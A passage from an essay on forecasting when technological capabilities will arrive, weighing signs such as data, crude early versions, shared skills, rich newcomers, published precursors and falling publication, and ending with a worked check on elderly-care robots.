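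Useful data can exist for decades before anyone has a method that can learn from them. Suppose a forecaster had predicted every New Year's Day from 1995 to 2015 that the growing archive of protein structures would lead to a solution to protein structure prediction within five years. All 21 predictions would have been wrong. A lack of suitable data is stronger evidence that a capability is not close, because someone first has to produce the data, and that usually takes a project large enough for outsiders to notice.

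### A crude version in a system built for something else

GPT-2's poor summaries came fifteen months before GPT-3, and GPT-3's short programs came fourteen months before the Codex paper. The warning was longer for exploits, since models could do a few beginner-level security tasks two years before Mythos Preview. In the case of the reactor, the crude version went unrecognized for more than four years, as physicists were splitting uranium while looking for heavier elements.

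To find out whether existing systems can already do part of the task, a forecaster has to test them on it, with several prompts and a score that gives partial credit. Ganguli and colleagues warned that whole areas of a model's competence may remain unknown until someone happens to supply the right input. The developer's list of what a system can do is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

Crude versions of a capability also give false alarms, and people who remember those can dismiss a real warning sign. In the 1960s, a program called ELIZA impressed many people by turning their statements into questions, but it did not lead to machines that understood language. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, compared the excitement about GPT-3 to the press reports about ELIZA and wrote that GPT-3's output "will not let it be part of any serious product". Six months later,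 OpenAI described Codex, a version of which already powered GitHub Copilot.

A forecaster could have distinguished ELIZA from GPT-2 by asking what happened when developers made each system larger. A larger ELIZA would have needed more hand-written rules and understood little more. GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2, used nearly the same design, and was much better. A crude ability is a much stronger warning if it has already improved from one version to the next without anyone working on it. Some crude abilities do fail to develop, since Lourie and colleagues found tasks on which better language models did worse, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

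### A wanted skill with the same components

Most of the skills needed to exploit software flaws are also used in ordinary debugging, which companies were eager to improve. A forecaster can check for such overlap by listing the skills a capability requires and marking the ones that somebody is already paying to develop.

Language models' abilities tend to improve together, even when their components are not obviously the same. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks, from academic questions to paid office work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. Some of this is only because newer models are better at most things,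 but the figure was still about 60% after Zhu adjusted for release dates. An ability that nobody is working on is therefore likely to improve along with the ones developers are pursuing, if a written test could measure it.

The exceptions can be large. Kimi K3 had strong benchmark scores but fell far behind in AISI's simulated attack. Zhu also found that, under the statistical methods that fit the data best, several factors predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark better than a single factor did. The general factor is therefore a reason to test for an ability but cannot replace the test.

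For physical capabilities, false alarms usually come from the component that isn't shared, such as the measurements that brain emulation still lacks. When most items on a list are marked, the forecaster should spend the remaining time on the unmarked ones.

### A rich newcomer

DeepMind was a well-funded newcomer to protein structure prediction, OpenAI to program synthesis, and wartime governments to nuclear physics. Outsiders can often spot such newcomers from their hiring, acquisitions and contest entries.

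Rich newcomers also fail often, as the history of driverless cars shows. Brooks listed 21 published forecasts about them as they stood in March 2017. By January 2021, twelve had missed their dates, a failure rate of at least 57%. In December 2020, Uber had given away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash. General Motors closed its own, Cruise, in December 2024, according to Brooks. Google's Waymo was carrying passengers in five major cities by 2025, with people available remotely to help the cars in unclear situations. A forecaster who treated each newcomer as a sign of imminent success would have been right only about Waymo, and several years too early. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that the ratio of "extraordinary hype events to actual extraordinary technologies" is far too high.

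Unlike most of these companies, DeepMind had already beaten the specialists in 2018, in a blind test that other people designed and judged, so outsiders could check the result. The driverless-car companies mostly chose their own streets, weather and passengers. A newcomer's money and announcements are weak evidence, much weaker than a win in someone else's test.

### A precursor already in print

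In 2018, Brooks predicted that AI's next big thing would rest on already published work, and he later counted the transformer paper as fulfilling that prediction. But the prediction did little to help him recognize the paper's importance. In January 2021 he wrote that he did not see "any real candidates" for the next big thing, although the transformer paper was three and a half years old and GPT-3, which is a transformer, had been public for seven months. He discussed GPT-3 at length in the same post, as an example of hype.

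The prediction was safe because it would have been true of nearly anything. New technologies build on older results, and people usually publish at least some of those results years in advance. In the TRACES study of five innovations, scientists had finished most of the relevant basic research ten years before each innovation appeared. Precursors of capabilities that have not arrived are also easy to find in print, such as papers on moving single atoms and mapping the wiring of brains.

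Suppose that at least one key precursor has been published for 99% of the capabilities that will arrive within five years and for 95% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Finding a published precursor would then raise a capability's forecast chance of arriving within five years from 10% to only 10.4%.

A precursor becomes informative when someone knows what it leads to. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* by studying induction heads, the components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Induction heads depend on a simpler component that keeps track of which token came before each one. Howe trained 30 small models with the same design and recorded when the simpler component formed. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the full ability (rank correlation 0.977)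 and typically gave warning about 15% of the training run in advance.

Howe then invented a language in which the simpler component was useful for a different reason, and trained ten models that could not acquire the full ability. The simpler component alone gave a false alarm in all ten models, while a rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave none. However, the models were small, and researchers had already worked out the ability's mechanism, which forecasters cannot rely on for a new capability.

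Knowing which precursors are still missing is therefore more useful than knowing whether any exist. In 1935 physicists did not know whether any element would release enough neutrons for a reactor. By the middle of 1939 they had a good candidate and rough measurements. The number of relevant papers had grown, but the more important change was that few pieces were still missing.

### A field that stops publishing

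Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist, inferred a secret weapons program from the disappearance of papers on fission. The inference worked because physicists had recently published so much. AI companies have been making this kind of inference harder by publishing less.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, its architecture or how OpenAI had built its training data. Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of open research, has since become more restrictive too. It now delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should appear, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times article. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The Financial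 Times article relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). If the researcher is right, the next key precursor to a capability may still be unpublished when a forecaster looks for it.

Many AI companies publish little or no research in scientific papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports a study of 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and the 317 companies together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study understates how much companies disclose because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many of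 them announce their results, though companies choose what to include in those posts. The article explains that AI companies have little reason to disclose more because nobody pays Google for using the transformer, whereas patents protect drug companies that publish their discoveries.

Other sources of information have narrowed too:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document describing its tests, and published a six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). It had promised the year before to report such results publicly.
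- In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited new models to small groups of customers at the request of the US government, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported. OpenAI expected wider access within weeks, but until then most outsiders could not test its model for crude new abilities.
- Both companies have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.
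- Both also have models that they have not released, some of which their own employees consider too dangerous to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

A six-month delay in publication matters little to a ten-year forecast but much more to a short-range one. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for six months, outsiders would have had eight months' warning of Codex instead of fourteen.

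General secrecy also weakens the inference Flyorov made. In the earlier illustration, complete silence had a probability of 0.9 if a secret program existed and 0.3 if it did not, so silence raised a forecaster's probability of a secret program from 50% to 75%. If companies publish little about anything, silence might have a probability of 0.8 even without a secret program, and the forecaster's probability would then rise only to 53%. When silence is normal, it is no longer good evidence that somebody is working on a capability or that nobody is.

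A sudden drop in published research can still be a warning sign. In December 2026, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) compared efforts by the National Security Agency, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, to a secret system of regulation. Liberal TR Haber's *US Spy Agency Pressed Big AI Labs to Pause Cryptography Probing* (2026) reported that the agency had urged the major AI companies to stop research on cryptography and that they had complied. If so, a forecaster who finds few papers from these companies on AI and code-breaking in 2027 should not conclude that the subject was a dead end. The shortage of papers would not prove hidden progress either, since the companies may have stopped the research.

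### Checking a robot for elderly care

The signs are more useful together, but only if they are partly independent. Suppose each of three signs appears before 90% of near capabilities and 50% of distant ones. One sign raises the probability that a capability is near from 10% to 17%, and three independent signs raise it to 39%. In practice, signs often have a common cause. GPT-3 could write crude programs, for example, because an improving general method had been applied to a dataset full of code. A forecaster who counted the programs, the method and the data as three separate signs would have been overconfident.

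In 2026, there seems to be no visible program to build a robot that can help an old person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks predicted in 2018 that nobody would deploy one before 2028, and in the summer of 2026 he declared the prediction correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had expected aging populations to persuade funders to pay for the basic research, but writes that this did not happen. That claim needs checking, because Japan has funded care robots for years and a search in English could miss relevant work. Brooks may still be right that no program aims at the whole set of tasks.

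| Sign | What a forecaster would find | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving general method | Fast progress in AI planning and language, much less in robot hands | Partly |
| Data containing the skill | Videos of caregivers, without the forces they apply | No |
| Crude version elsewhere | No reliable demonstration of even one of the tasks | No |
| Shared components | Balance, grasping and moving through cluttered rooms | Partly |
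| Rich newcomer | Humanoid-robot companies that are aiming at other work | Nearby |
| Precursor in print | Almost certainly | Yes, but it says little |
| Field that stops publishing | No busy field that has suddenly gone quiet | No |

The missing data matter most. To lift someone safely, a caregiver responds to small shifts in the person's weight, which a camera barely records. A company could collect the data with pressure-sensing gloves, but many caregivers and patients would have to take part, and few people want to be recorded while they wash. Outsiders would be able to see such a project under way.

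The shared components are the best reason to expect faster progress. Investors have put billions of dollars into humanoid robots for factories and housework, and much of what those robots need would also be useful in a care home. But they don't need to support a frail person, who may slip or suddenly grab hold and, unlike a shirt, can be injured if dropped. Brooks expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless someone develops new kinds of mechanical systems. His judgment deserves some caution, given what he wrote about GPT-3, but others can check that there has been no demonstration.

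A lack of news is also more informative about care robots than about software. An AI company can discover a new ability on its own computers, but a company developing a care robot eventually has to test it on old people. Their families and care homes would know about the tests, so the work would be hard to keep secret for long.

The check therefore supports Brooks's forecast that no such robot will be in use before 2028. The signs give weaker support to his claim that the real date is "much, much further away", because other companies are already paying to improve many of the parts. A forecaster should reconsider if a robot built for housework can repeatedly move a person-sized dummy from a bed to a chair in a test that its maker did not design.
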